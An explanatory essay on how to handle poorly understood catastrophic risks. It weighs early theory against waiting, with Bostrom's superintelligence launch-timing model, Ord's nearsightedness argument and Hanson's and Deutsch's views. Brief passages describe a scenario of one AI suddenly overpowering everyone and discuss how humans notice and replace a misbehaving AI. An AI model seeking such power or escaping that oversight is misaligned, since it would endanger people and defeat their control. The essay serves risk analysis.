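# Is advancing theory the right way to handle catastrophic risks that are not yet understood?

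## What it means for a catastrophic risk not to be understood

A catastrophic risk is a danger of disaster on a global scale. The worst are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Scientists understand some catastrophic risks fairly well. For example, they know how an asteroid would do its damage and roughly how often a large one hits Earth. Other risks are little more than suspicions, and there are presumably some that nobody has thought of. People who work on the long-term future disagree about how to handle these poorly understood risks. One proposal is to advance theory now, which means working out how such dangers could arise and unfold before any of them appears. Whether this is a good proposal depends on what exactly people don't understand and what kind of theory they would advance.

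### Risk as a matter of knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, calls this perhaps the most canonical definition to date. Catastrophic risks are a wider class that also includes disasters from which humanity could recover. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) points out that wars and plagues have caused death on a global scale more than once, and societies have learned something from each. Existential risks do not allow that kind of learning, and Bostrom lists the futility of trial and error among their distinguishing features.

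Extinction alone would be a poor definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) observes that humanity will eventually die out anyway, so the concern can only be premature extinction. She also lists outcomes that would be about as bad even if humanity survived, such as a totalitarian regime that never ends, or a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. If an event counts as an existential catastrophe only when most of the value of the future is in fact lost, people living through a totalitarian takeover could not be sure it was one, because the regime might fall after a decade. But people have to judge the risk of such a takeover beforehand, on whatever evidence they have.

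Some of the people building the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its time. On his account, a risk exists if there is some probability of disaster given what people know at the time. Theory can therefore remove or add a risk without changing anything in the physical world. A calculation showing that a bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere improves an estimate but doesn't make anyone physically safer. The better estimate is useful only if somebody would otherwise have made a different decision.

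### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes people know how a disaster would happen but not how likely it is, so researchers can at least state the question they need to answer. Nuclear war is the clearest example. People can describe how it would start and what the weapons would do to cities, but in 2002 Bostrom could not say whether an all-out war would exterminate humanity, because the effects on climate and the prospects of survivors reduced to stone-age conditions were uncertain. For asteroids, by contrast, he could cite an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years.

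A catastrophe may also be possible today without anyone having noticed. The nuclear powers had kept their arsenals for decades before scientists in the early 1980s began to fear nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight and harvests fail.

Other dangers are not yet possible because they need technology that does not exist. EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Other nuclear scientists dismissed the possibility of getting energy from the atom, and the first bombs followed just over a decade later. A survey of the world's hazards made a generation before Szilard would have left out nuclear war, even if it had covered every explosive and factory of its time perfectly.

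An unrecognised risk is a danger that nobody has yet identified. It may already be possible, or it may depend on an invention nobody has conceived. A careful search through present-day chemicals, experiments and ecosystems has some chance of finding the first kind but will probably miss the second, so the two call for different work.

The boundaries are not always clear. Self-replicating nanoscale robots that could consume the biosphere would require future technology, but Bostrom has already described the danger, so the ignorance concerns its probability and much of its mechanism. Interactions between risks are also hard to classify. Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, imagines a regional nuclear war that strikes when species loss has already weakened the global ecosystem, pushing it into a collapse that neither event would have caused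 alone. Both dangers are widely recognised, and only their combination has been overlooked.

### The blank entry on the list

Writers on extinction recognized early that their lists of risks were incomplete. The foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book recalls a lecture at the Royal Institution at the start of the twentieth century, in which H. G. Wells said it was impossible to show why certain things should not destroy the human race. The philosopher John Leslie included unknown risks in his catalogue of neglected risks in *The End of the World* (1996). The catalogue, which Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) reproduces, lists natural and man-made disasters separately and ends each group with "Something-we-know-not-what". Leslie compared the man-made version to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a nasty surprise caused by technology, but thought there was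 nothing more to say about it.

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes: sudden extinction ("bangs"), human survival with development permanently thwarted ("crunches"), an advanced future that realises only a small part of what was possible ("shrieks"), and a slow, irrevocable decay of whatever people value ("whimpers"). Every class includes the entry "something unforeseen". Bostrom listed the bangs roughly from most to least probable, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. It is striking that he ranked an unidentified danger seventh of eleven, above asteroids and natural pandemics.

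He gives a reason for taking such entries seriously when he discusses accidents in physics experiments. Physicists discover strange phenomena all the time, so even if every accident imagined so far turned out to be impossible, that would be only modest comfort about the ones no one has imagined yet.

When a catastrophic risk has not been identified, nobody knows what to do about it. According to Beard and Torres, early researchers on existential risk mostly traced the chain of causes from a trigger to a catastrophe, then looked for a link to break. Without a known trigger, there is no chain to trace. One way to describe the case for theory is that it would identify some of these unknown risks.

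### What could be found out at all

How much theory can help with a risk that is not understood depends on why people are ignorant of it. Torres, an author on existential risk who was then publishing as Phil Torres, separates three cases. In the first, ignorance is relative to the person. A man who ignores the forecast and drives into a hurricane needed no new science, because other people knew about the danger and he could have asked them. In the second, ignorance is relative to knowledge, because science has not advanced far enough. Torres's example is the car, which many people around 1900 welcomed as an environmental saviour because it would rid cities of horse manure. On Torres's account, the effect of the cars' carbon dioxide on the climate was unknowable in practice, because climatology lacked the theory. That may be slightly too strong, since Torres also reports that scientists in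 the 1930s had found a warming trend in temperature records going back to 1865. Some of the evidence was therefore available well before the 1960s, when geoscientists still believed that climate changed only over thousands of years.

The remaining kind of ignorance comes from the limits of the human mind. Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, compares humans with chipmunks. A chipmunk cannot form the concept of an electron, so it can never know anything about electrons or realize that it is missing something. Human brains also evolved, so there may be dangers that no human science could ever describe. Torres concludes that everyone should raise their estimate of the chance of annihilation, whatever it was before.

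Boudry and co-authors (2023) offer a good reply to the general claim that the human mind can never solve some mysteries. They distinguish what the brain can do alone from what it can do with tools. People can combine tools to extend their thinking, with no obvious limit, so anyone who calls a mystery permanent should have to show that no combination would bring a solution nearer. That would be very hard to show. Torres partly concedes the point by admitting that physicists handle extra dimensions mathematically although they cannot picture them. The mathematics may be enough to avoid a disaster, since a physicist who can calculate that an experiment is dangerous does not need to visualise why.

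If some dangers are beyond human understanding, human theory is useless against them, and so is waiting for it to improve. Torres takes this as an argument for building a superintelligence that could understand more than humans can. Without one, only preparations that don't depend on understanding the danger would help. The dispute about whether to advance theory is therefore about dangers that people don't yet understand but could.

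### What "advancing theory" covers

The phrase can refer to at least three activities, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

The narrowest kind of theory is the science of a particular hazard, such as calculating whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air or modelling the smoke from burning cities. It requires that someone has already identified the hazard, so it suits cases where a mechanism has been proposed but its probability is unknown.

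Torres holds that the extent of our ignorance relative to our knowledge is a strong argument for accelerating science in any way possible, since nobody can say in advance which theory will expose the next danger. This is reasonable for risks that nobody has identified yet, but accelerating all of science is indiscriminate, because an advance that exposes a danger may also supply the means of doing harm.

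Strategic research examines how dangers, technologies and institutions affect one another. Bostrom wanted to know, for instance, how much harder it is to design a worldwide defence against destructive nanobots than to design the nanobots, and how likely one powerful technology is to arrive before another. He also called for research on ethics, policy and method, including what humanity can infer from having survived so far. This work can begin while the hazard is only roughly understood, though there may be little evidence to test its conclusions against.

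### Revealed and created dangers

New knowledge can reveal a danger or create one. A revealed danger existed before anyone knew about it. For example, studies in the 1980s suggested that the largest volcanic eruptions could throw enough particles into the stratosphere to block the sun. Volcanoes had been capable of this all along, and people were no safer for not knowing it. A created danger becomes possible only because someone can now act on the new knowledge. A rough test is to ask whether the catastrophe could have happened without the discovery.

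Some discoveries can be used either to protect people or to harm them. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The paper revealed a weakness in vaccines that vaccine designers would want to know about, but it also showed anyone with bad intentions roughly what to try. Whether theory is a protection or a hazard in such a case depends on who uses it first and how quickly.

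### Two things one can postpone

Much of the argument about timing conflates when to do protective work with when to allow exposure. Protective work is anything people do to prevent a catastrophe or make it less severe, including research on it. Exposure begins when the catastrophe becomes possible, such as when a technology is first used.

Bostrom gives an example of postponing protective work and another of postponing exposure. Among the risks he calls whimpers is conquest by a hostile alien civilisation in the far future, and he says that because people today can do nothing about it, they can safely leave it to later generations. Elsewhere he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that defend against them, so that exposure comes later, or at least after the defences. He doubts that a complete ban on a commercially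 attractive technology could ever hold, so he hopes instead to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

Expecting to understand a risk better later is a reason to put off research, and for some technologies it may also be a reason to put off the technology. But the two delays have nearly opposite effects. Postponing exposure lengthens the lead time, the interval between recognising a danger and being exposed to it, while postponing protective work uses up the lead time if the date of exposure stays the same. We can't postpone exposure to natural hazards such as volcanoes. Even when a disaster is distant, the work can't always wait. Bostrom mentions a possible future in which evolutionary competition slowly eliminates whatever humans value. This might take very long, but near-term choices could decide whether it happens.

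Torres imagines a collider experiment, due in six years, that would be catastrophic. Only "Theory X", which physicists will reach in ten years, could reveal the danger. Torres concludes that science should move faster, because if physicists had the theory in five years, they could call off the experiment. But delaying the experiment to year eleven would work just as well, and faster science helps only if the experiment's date stays fixed. If all physics moved twice as fast, the theory would arrive in year five and the experiment would run in year three, still before the theory. The example supports getting the theory before the exposure, which speeding up all of science does not guarantee.

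### Four positions

Four broad responses to poorly understood risks compete for attention and money. Those who would advance theory now hold that explanatory knowledge takes time to build and that people should have it before they are exposed to the risk. Those who would wait until the conditions for a risk arise reply that early researchers can't tell what problem they need to solve, and that later researchers will have better tools and real cases to study. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for restraint in a 2000 magazine article, on the grounds that some technologies are so dangerous that society should limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. Advocates of general resilience would rather strengthen humanity's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, which doesn't require anyone to predict what the shocks will be.

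## The case for leaving a risk until its conditions arise

Leaving a risk until its conditions arise means postponing protective work until the danger has taken a form people can examine. Someone can favour this and still believe the danger is very large. Bostrom's 2002 survey of existential risks includes one danger he would leave for later and one he would not, and comparing them helps show what someone who defends waiting has to establish.

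Bostrom would leave the risk of conquest by hostile aliens until later, since nobody can do anything about it now, but he would not wait to address the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition. In his account, beings who spend some of their resources on play and other unproductive pursuits lose ground to beings who spend everything on competing, and may eventually die out. A society could correct this by taxing the pure competitors, but every other society would have to do the same, because any that refused would outgrow the rest. Bostrom suspects that once this process or a race to colonise space has begun, it may be impossible to stop, so the only feasible remedy may be to prevent either from starting.

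Both losses could lie far in the future, so distance doesn't explain why he treats them differently. In the evolutionary case, people living closer to the loss might no longer be able to prevent it. A good argument for waiting therefore has to include a reason to think later people will still have the means and time to act.

The alien example is also rather too easy, because waiting loses nothing if nobody can do anything useful today. A stronger claim is that waiting is better even when people could do something useful now, because the same effort would achieve more later. Bostrom comes close to this when he discusses runaway global warming, but he says only that people will hopefully have the technology to counteract it by the time it becomes truly dangerous, which is not yet an argument for waiting.

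### Nearsightedness

The philosopher Toby Ord gives an argument for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might later turn out that AI was not the most important risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical work. Although she could not be expected to foresee all this, Ord thinks one could blame her for exposing herself to so much bad luck when she might have done the work later, with a better idea of what was needed.

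Ord calls the general problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is in time, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a threat is therefore worth more if it is done later. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

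He doesn't derive this figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess, though not an outlandish one. He gives four ways for early research to lose value: it may address the wrong risk, it may take the wrong approach, other people may have done it anyway, and later tools may make it easier. If each of these independently halved the value of the work, early research would be worth a sixteenth as much. If each removed only a fifth, it would keep about 40% of its value, and the case for delay would be much weaker. The strength of that case therefore depends heavily on how poor our view of the particular threat is.

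The best objection to waiting is that a threat becomes clearer partly because the technology behind it gets closer and partly because people study it, and if everyone waited, nobody would do the studying. The argument from nearsightedness is also useful only to someone who can tell roughly how far away a threat is. Ord could estimate this for AI, but nobody can for an unrecognised risk, which might be five years away or five hundred.

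Ord can answer the first part of this objection, because he doesn't recommend that everyone wait. He thinks some work is much more valuable when done early, including working out where later effort should go.

### Work that gains from an early start

Ord names four effects that favour early work. The simplest is course setting, which is work that helps people choose a better direction. Suppose a movement is training many specialists to fight one risk when it should be training generalists. The sooner an inquiry reveals the mistake, the less effort the movement wastes. Ord offers his own essay as an example of course setting.

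Self-improvement is also worth more when it is done early. A degree, for example, is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, because there are more years in which to use it. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep as self-improvement. These include political influence and better-run organisations, and he thinks lowering the chance that an organisation or movement will collapse is particularly important.

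Ord defines growth as using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested at a few percent above inflation would buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can yield far more for a while, because recruits recruit others. Ord suggests that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours later. Growth slows once the movement has reached the people most naturally interested. Ord warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or fall apart.

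The remaining effect is serial depth, the number of research steps that people must take one after another, just as builders must finish the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth. If protection against a risk needs a long chain of discoveries, a large team hired at the last moment can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this effect. He accepts that some research should happen before the final year, but the examples he knows from business suggest a lead of a couple of years at most. Those examples may be a poor guide to fundamental research. Waiting until a danger was five years away would lose very little if the chain of discoveries took two years, but would leave too little time if it took thirty.

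Ord concludes that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth before moving to research on specific risks. He thinks early work of the right kind could produce ten times as much value. If this estimate and his guess about specific research use the same baseline, the best and worst uses of an hour today differ in value by a factor of a hundred.

Ord therefore supports waiting only in part. He would postpone most research on particular hazards, but he wants strategic research early, and that is one of the things people mean by advancing theory. He also says some specialist research may have to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible or which parts of it deserve attention. This exception matters a great deal for poorly understood dangers, because those are the main open questions when a danger is little more than a suspicion.

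He insists that such research is worthwhile only for its effects on direction, capacity or growth. It can also make a subject respectable enough to attract academics, or keep a movement from becoming so abstract that nobody will fund it. An early study is therefore worth doing if its result could change what people do next, which is usually not true of early attempts at a detailed solution.

Ord based his timetable on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. That left some 25 to 35 years before most of the AI risk would arrive. He proposed a decade of mainly strategic and capacity-building work, with more research on specific risks in the decades after. That decade ended in 2024, so a reader who still accepts his dates should already be moving towards specific research on AI, and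 one who now expects AI sooner should have moved earlier. The same reasoning still favours delaying specific research on the risks of the 22nd century, which Ord thinks may well hold more existential risk than the 21st.

### Learning from the real system

The stronger reason to expect better work later is that researchers may be able to study the dangerous thing itself. Nearsightedness would matter less if their only advantage were more years of research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds this idea into a mathematical model of when people should launch superintelligence, given that it might kill everyone and might also cure ageing. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is the broadly human-level capability that would lead to it. Bostrom doesn't define either term precisely, because he thinks the model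 doesn't depend on where one ends and the other begins.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

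Waiting becomes interesting once the risk can fall. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe from an immediate launch, and let safety work reduce it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years the chance is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, which would drop to m₁, or 1/1,400, after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

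(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At the threshold level of risk, another year of safety work would be expected to save about as many lives as would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is roughly 19%, and a system that starts with a 50% risk reaches it after 9.4 years. With progress of only 1% a year, the best choice for the same system is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With progress of 99% a year, a delay of about a year is enough. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly, but not too slowly.

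Bostrom then drops the assumption that progress is steady and divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1 nobody has a system capable of AGI. Researchers can study its precursors and develop theoretical frameworks, but they don't know which algorithms and architectures will matter. Phase 2 begins when the system exists and lasts until its developers deploy it widely. Researchers can now test the real system in confined conditions and may use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall".

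The burst fades as researchers use up the easier problems, so he splits Phase 2 into four stages. The table gives the rates from one of his eight scenarios. The last column follows from those rates by arithmetic.

| Stage | Length | Fall in risk per year | Fall over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: no such system yet | 5 years | 10% | 41% |
| Phase 2a: first months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
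| Phase 2b: easiest problems solved | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Phase 2c: back to the earlier pace | 5 years | 10% | 41% |
| Phase 2d: fundamental research | no limit | 2% | no limit |

On these figures, the first sixteen months of work with the real system remove 48% of the remaining risk, more than the five years of work before it existed. The best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, under four months if it is 20%, and zero if it is 1%. This version also assumes that later years of life count for less, that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, and that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

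The rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research progresses with or without such a system, and Bostrom presents the figures as scenarios. They also directly affect the results. Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some pause is best in 44 combinations of circumstances, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly when one assumed stage gives way to a slower one. The model can show what follows if learning is fastest just after the real system appears, but it can't establish whether learning will be fastest then. In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

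Even on its own assumptions, the model gives less support to idleness than one might expect, because Phase 1 reduces the risk only through the safety research people do during it. In the scenarios where Phase 1 lasts twenty years and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, Phase 1 removes 88% of the risk, far more than the windfall does. The windfall means that a year of research is worth more when the system is there to study, but this doesn't imply that the earlier years are worth little.

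Bostrom also concludes that if the best learning happens in Phase 2, it can be better to get there sooner, which many people who favour waiting would dislike. He lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the pause. In the table's scenario with an initial risk of 20%, the best launch then comes 3.7 years before Phase 1 would otherwise have ended. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But hurrying to the point where a danger can be studied uses up lead time, and the plan works only if someone can stop there.

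The most serious practical objection to relying on a windfall is that there may be no interval in which the dangerous thing exists and people can study it, but it can't yet cause a catastrophe. The builders of the first atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere, and they had no such interval, because if they were right, the first full test would have caused the disaster. With AI, competition could eliminate the interval. Bostrom imagines a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that the leaders are currently only a few months apart. He replies that a clear case for caution might persuade the next developer to stop too, or that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, though he doesn't claim that either would happen. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work could move to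 less scrupulous developers, or a brief halt could become a permanent ban.

The model also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, so each year of delay does great harm. If the initial risk is 50%, the 1.3-year pause in the scenario above still ends in a launch with roughly a 15% chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cares about future generations would find this very hard to accept, since those generations would lose everything to extinction and comparatively little to a delay. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his own work from 2003, in which he found that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce existential risk. He defends the 2026 paper by saying that it examines one set of considerations at a time and doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The recommendation of a short pause therefore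 depends on whose lives count, although the reason to expect a windfall does not.

In a further version, nobody knows how risky the system is when it first appears. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario from the table, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results justify an earlier launch. This is perhaps the most persuasive form of the case for waiting. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open for such information quasi-option value. Bostrom points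 out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### Waiting for problems to show themselves

The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Ord or Bostrom. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with researchers who study the future of AI, he agrees that AI will at some point deserve a fair amount of effort but doubts that the time has come. He says people should wait for most things to "show themselves in a substantial form" before trying to foresee and solve the problems they might cause. He accepts that there can be exceptions, but thinks people who want to work on a risk early should have to show that it is one.

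Hanson's interviewers suggest that early work could at least build a field of trained people and shared knowledge. He asks them to imagine people in the year 1000 assigned to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and says it would have been absurd for them to found a field. He argues that the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until it is needed, and that being off by a factor of ten is crazy.

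Hanson's rule is sensible, but it favours waiting only when the danger is far away, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century off and perhaps several. In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, his interviewer Bergal (2019) suspected that this forecast explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI, since AI researchers typically gave a figure of about 50 years. Hanson replies that the researchers' answers are inconsistent. In a survey, the dates they gave for when most people would lose their jobs were about twice as far away as those they gave for when computers would be able to do almost everything. He takes this as a sign that people are overconfident about distant, abstract matters. He may be right, but an inconsistent forecast could be wrong in either direction. The eight scenarios in Bostrom's 2026 paper put AGI between zero and twenty years away. These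 are inputs, not predictions, but anyone who finds them realistic should conclude from Hanson's rule that work should start now on a field that takes twenty years to build.

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds an argument that depends less on dates. People have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how those systems performed particular tasks. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. Companies and armies already have ways to handle the risk that managers or generals will stop obeying the owners or governments above them. Hanson expects AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, so that people can mostly handle problems as they appear.

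Critics reply that some dangers arrive too suddenly for waiting to work. In the best-known version of this objection, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a world of weak, slowly improving computers in which a single AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. Hanson accepts that early work would make sense in such a world. If AI were going to arrive all at once, at an unknown moment with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which he considers high enough to act on.

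Hanson replies that innovation rarely comes in such large jumps. The most cited papers in any field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and the best locomotives improved through many small steps and a few larger ones. He thinks AI will probably progress in a similar way. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary progress but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because an unusually large jump could be rare and still account for most of the danger. Hanson partly allows for this, since he doesn't mind small groups spending modest budgets on unlikely scenarios. He objects that so many people who think about the long-term future treat this scenario as the default.

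Gradual change may not be safe either. The evolutionary competition Bostrom describes would probably take a very long time, and people might watch it happen without being able to stop it. Ordinary technologies present the same difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people understand the harm a technology does, it may be too entrenched to change. Hanson considers a related fear, that AI might speed up the drift of culture and institutions away from whatever keeps the present world stable. He answers that this is a worry about change in general, and that people who have it should try to slow all large changes rather than concentrate on AI. That may be a fair criticism of their priorities, but it doesn't show that they could safely leave the problem until later.

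In 2002, Bostrom discussed whether the public would support forceful action against a dangerous technology before anyone had seen what it could do. He wrote that waiting for a demonstration was not an option "because it might itself be the end". Hanson's approach therefore depends on warning signs that come well short of catastrophe. He expects AI to provide them, which is plausible for a technology that spreads through the economy in small steps. It would be much less plausible for a physics experiment that either destroys the planet or does nothing.

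Hanson also argues that early alarm can use up public trust. If people hear for decades about a danger that doesn't appear, they may dismiss the warnings when it finally does. Bostrom has a similar worry about calls to pause AI. If nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows, those who made them lose credibility. A pause that comes too early may also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would help. These concerns count against public campaigns more than against research, since a small group can study a risk without frightening anyone.

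### Saving now and spending later

Hanson proposes that people who care about a distant risk invest their money now and pay for analysis once they know more. At a return of 3% above inflation, money doubles in about 23 years and grows roughly nineteenfold in a century. Ord guesses that specific research may also be worth ten times as much later. If so, a sum invested at that rate for 25 years and then spent on such research could do about twenty times as much good as the same sum spent on it today.

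Ord's essay supports part of this plan. He counts money among the general-purpose resources that remain useful despite nearsightedness, because its owners can direct it to whatever turns out to matter. But he puts political influence and committed advocates in the same category, and he thinks a movement can grow much faster than an investment while there are still interested people to reach. On his account, leaving early money in the stock market may be a poor use of it.

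One objection to saving is that governments and companies may be spending heavily by the time the danger is obvious, so a private fund would add little. A small sum might matter more today, while hardly anyone is working on the problem. Someone who favors waiting can accept this and still decline to fund early research. If other people will deal with the risk when it comes, the money may be better spent on another cause.

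A harder problem is that more money doesn't always produce knowledge faster. Researchers need years of training, and some work has to be done in sequence, so adding people can't always speed it up. If a fund opens five years before exposure, there might be few qualified people to hire and too little time for the work. Hanson can answer that progress will be gradual and that a slowly growing danger leaves time to recruit and train researchers, but this depends on his forecast of the lead time being accurate.

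The savers would also need to know when to start spending. Hanson suggests tracking how quickly machines are taking over jobs in the United States as one possible signal for AI. The managers of a fund could agree in advance to release money once such a measure passed a certain level. But they can choose a measure only if somebody has already described the danger well enough to say what its approach would look like. They would have no measure to watch for an unrecognised risk, so the money could still be unspent when the danger arrived.

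## The case for advancing theory now

The case for advancing theory starts from the premise that anyone who waits for a danger to appear will recognise it only if someone has already worked out what it would look like. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, makes the most ambitious version of the case. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the best protection against unforeseen dangers is to gain knowledge quickly. Other writers argue only for early research on strategy.

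### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch outlined the argument in a lecture (2005) before developing it in the book. He starts from the claim that problems are inevitable, though no particular problem is. Human knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete, so people will always be ignorant of something that turns out to matter.

People can take precautions only against problems they foresee. For the rest, he says, they have to be good at fixing things after they go wrong. His example is global warming. He thinks it was probably already too late to avoid a disaster by the time anyone knew about the problem, and in 2005 he wanted far more research on how to lower the temperature and how to live with a higher one.

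Deutsch argues that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or something people could bring about if they knew how (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity*). Barnum's (2012) review of Deutsch's book, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, explains that Deutsch believes every regularity in nature has an explanation. So if people could never make some change, whatever they learned, their constant failure would be a regularity, and a law of nature would explain it. When people fail at something physics allows, then, they fail because they did not know enough in time. In *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch calls this view optimism, though he means it mainly as an explanation of failure and does not promise success.

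David Deutsch concludes that to prepare for unforeseeable disasters, people need "rapid progress in science and technology and as much wealth as possible", a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*. By wealth he means all the physical changes that people can cause. In this sense, a society that can build spacecraft quickly is wealthier than one that merely owns more gold.

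The argument is stronger on what is possible than on what is likely. Deutsch's claim about physics applies to a given time and given resources, and physics may rule out a rescue from some disasters in the time people have. He mentions that a supernova a few light years away would kill everyone on Earth. People would see the explosion only when its radiation reached them, so they could survive only if they had already understood how stars age and built a defence.

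Needing knowledge also does not mean needing all knowledge to grow faster. Even if every failure is due to ignorance, a society with a limited budget has to choose which ignorance to reduce. Solutions create new problems, a point the psychologist Steven Pinker includes in his summary of Deutsch's creed for Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. If faster progress brings new dangers and new defences forward equally, nobody is clearly safer. This worry is behind Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one.

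Deutsch's preference for fixing problems is sensible when people survive the first failure and can learn from it. Nobody can repair an existential catastrophe. To protect themselves from one, people need to know about the danger early enough to act, and they need to know the remedy.

### Precaution turned against itself

Some people would respond to unforeseen dangers by innovating more cautiously. Deutsch attacks a strict form of the precautionary principle, under which people avoid everything they do not know to be safe. He calls this blind pessimism.

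His reply, which Eliason quotes at length, begins with civilisations that failed. They were poor, their technology was feeble and their explanations of the world were full of mistakes, so caution about innovation was the wrong policy for them. Anyone who recommends caution today must think that the present is an exception. But nobody can be sure that present knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that present wealth is enough to deal with surprises. Standing still might therefore be unsafe, so anyone who avoids whatever might be unsafe should innovate instead, which would always have helped in the past. Naval (2023) gives a simpler version in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Deutsch, arguing that civilisation has never followed the precautionary principle, so starting now would not be cautious.

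Deutsch's argument counts against the strict principle, which rules out every option, including inaction. It gives much weaker support for innovating without restraint. Past civilisations could ruin themselves, but they had no technology that could kill everyone on Earth, so their history can't show that innovation is safe for people who might have such technology. Any such record is also biased, as Torres describes, because survivors will always look back on a past without a catastrophe that killed all observers, however dangerous that past was. Deutsch's argument is also compatible with a milder principle of taking extra care over steps that nobody could reverse.

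### Getting the theory before the experiment

In Torres's collider example, the catastrophic experiment is due in six years, and Theory X, which would expose the danger, is due in ten. Faster science may bring both forward, so which comes first depends on their relative speed. If work on the theory goes k times as fast as expected and preparations for the experiment go j times as fast, the theory arrives after 10/k years and the experiment takes place after 6/j years. The theory therefore comes first only if k/j is greater than 10/6, or about 1.67. Doubling the speed of work on the theory is enough if preparations for the experiment stay on schedule or go a tenth faster, but not if they go a quarter faster.

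People would therefore have to speed up work on the theories that reveal dangers relative to the work that exposes people to them, which is much harder when nobody knows which theories those are. Torres also assumes that whoever runs the experiment would stop once the theory was available, which requires an institution willing to give up its plans.

### Considerations that reverse a plan

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) explains why research into which work to speed up could matter more than almost anything else. He imagines a hiker who is using a compass to fine-tune her direction and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere and her adjustments are worthless. Bostrom calls a discovery like this a crucial consideration, meaning an idea or fact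 that would require a major change of direction or priority if people took it into account.

His example from technology policy is whether people who worry about existential risk should want more funding for nanotechnology. Each consideration in the table seems to overturn the conclusion drawn from the previous one.

| Consideration | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could bring benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
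| Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, and it would be worse if only irresponsible people did | Fund it |
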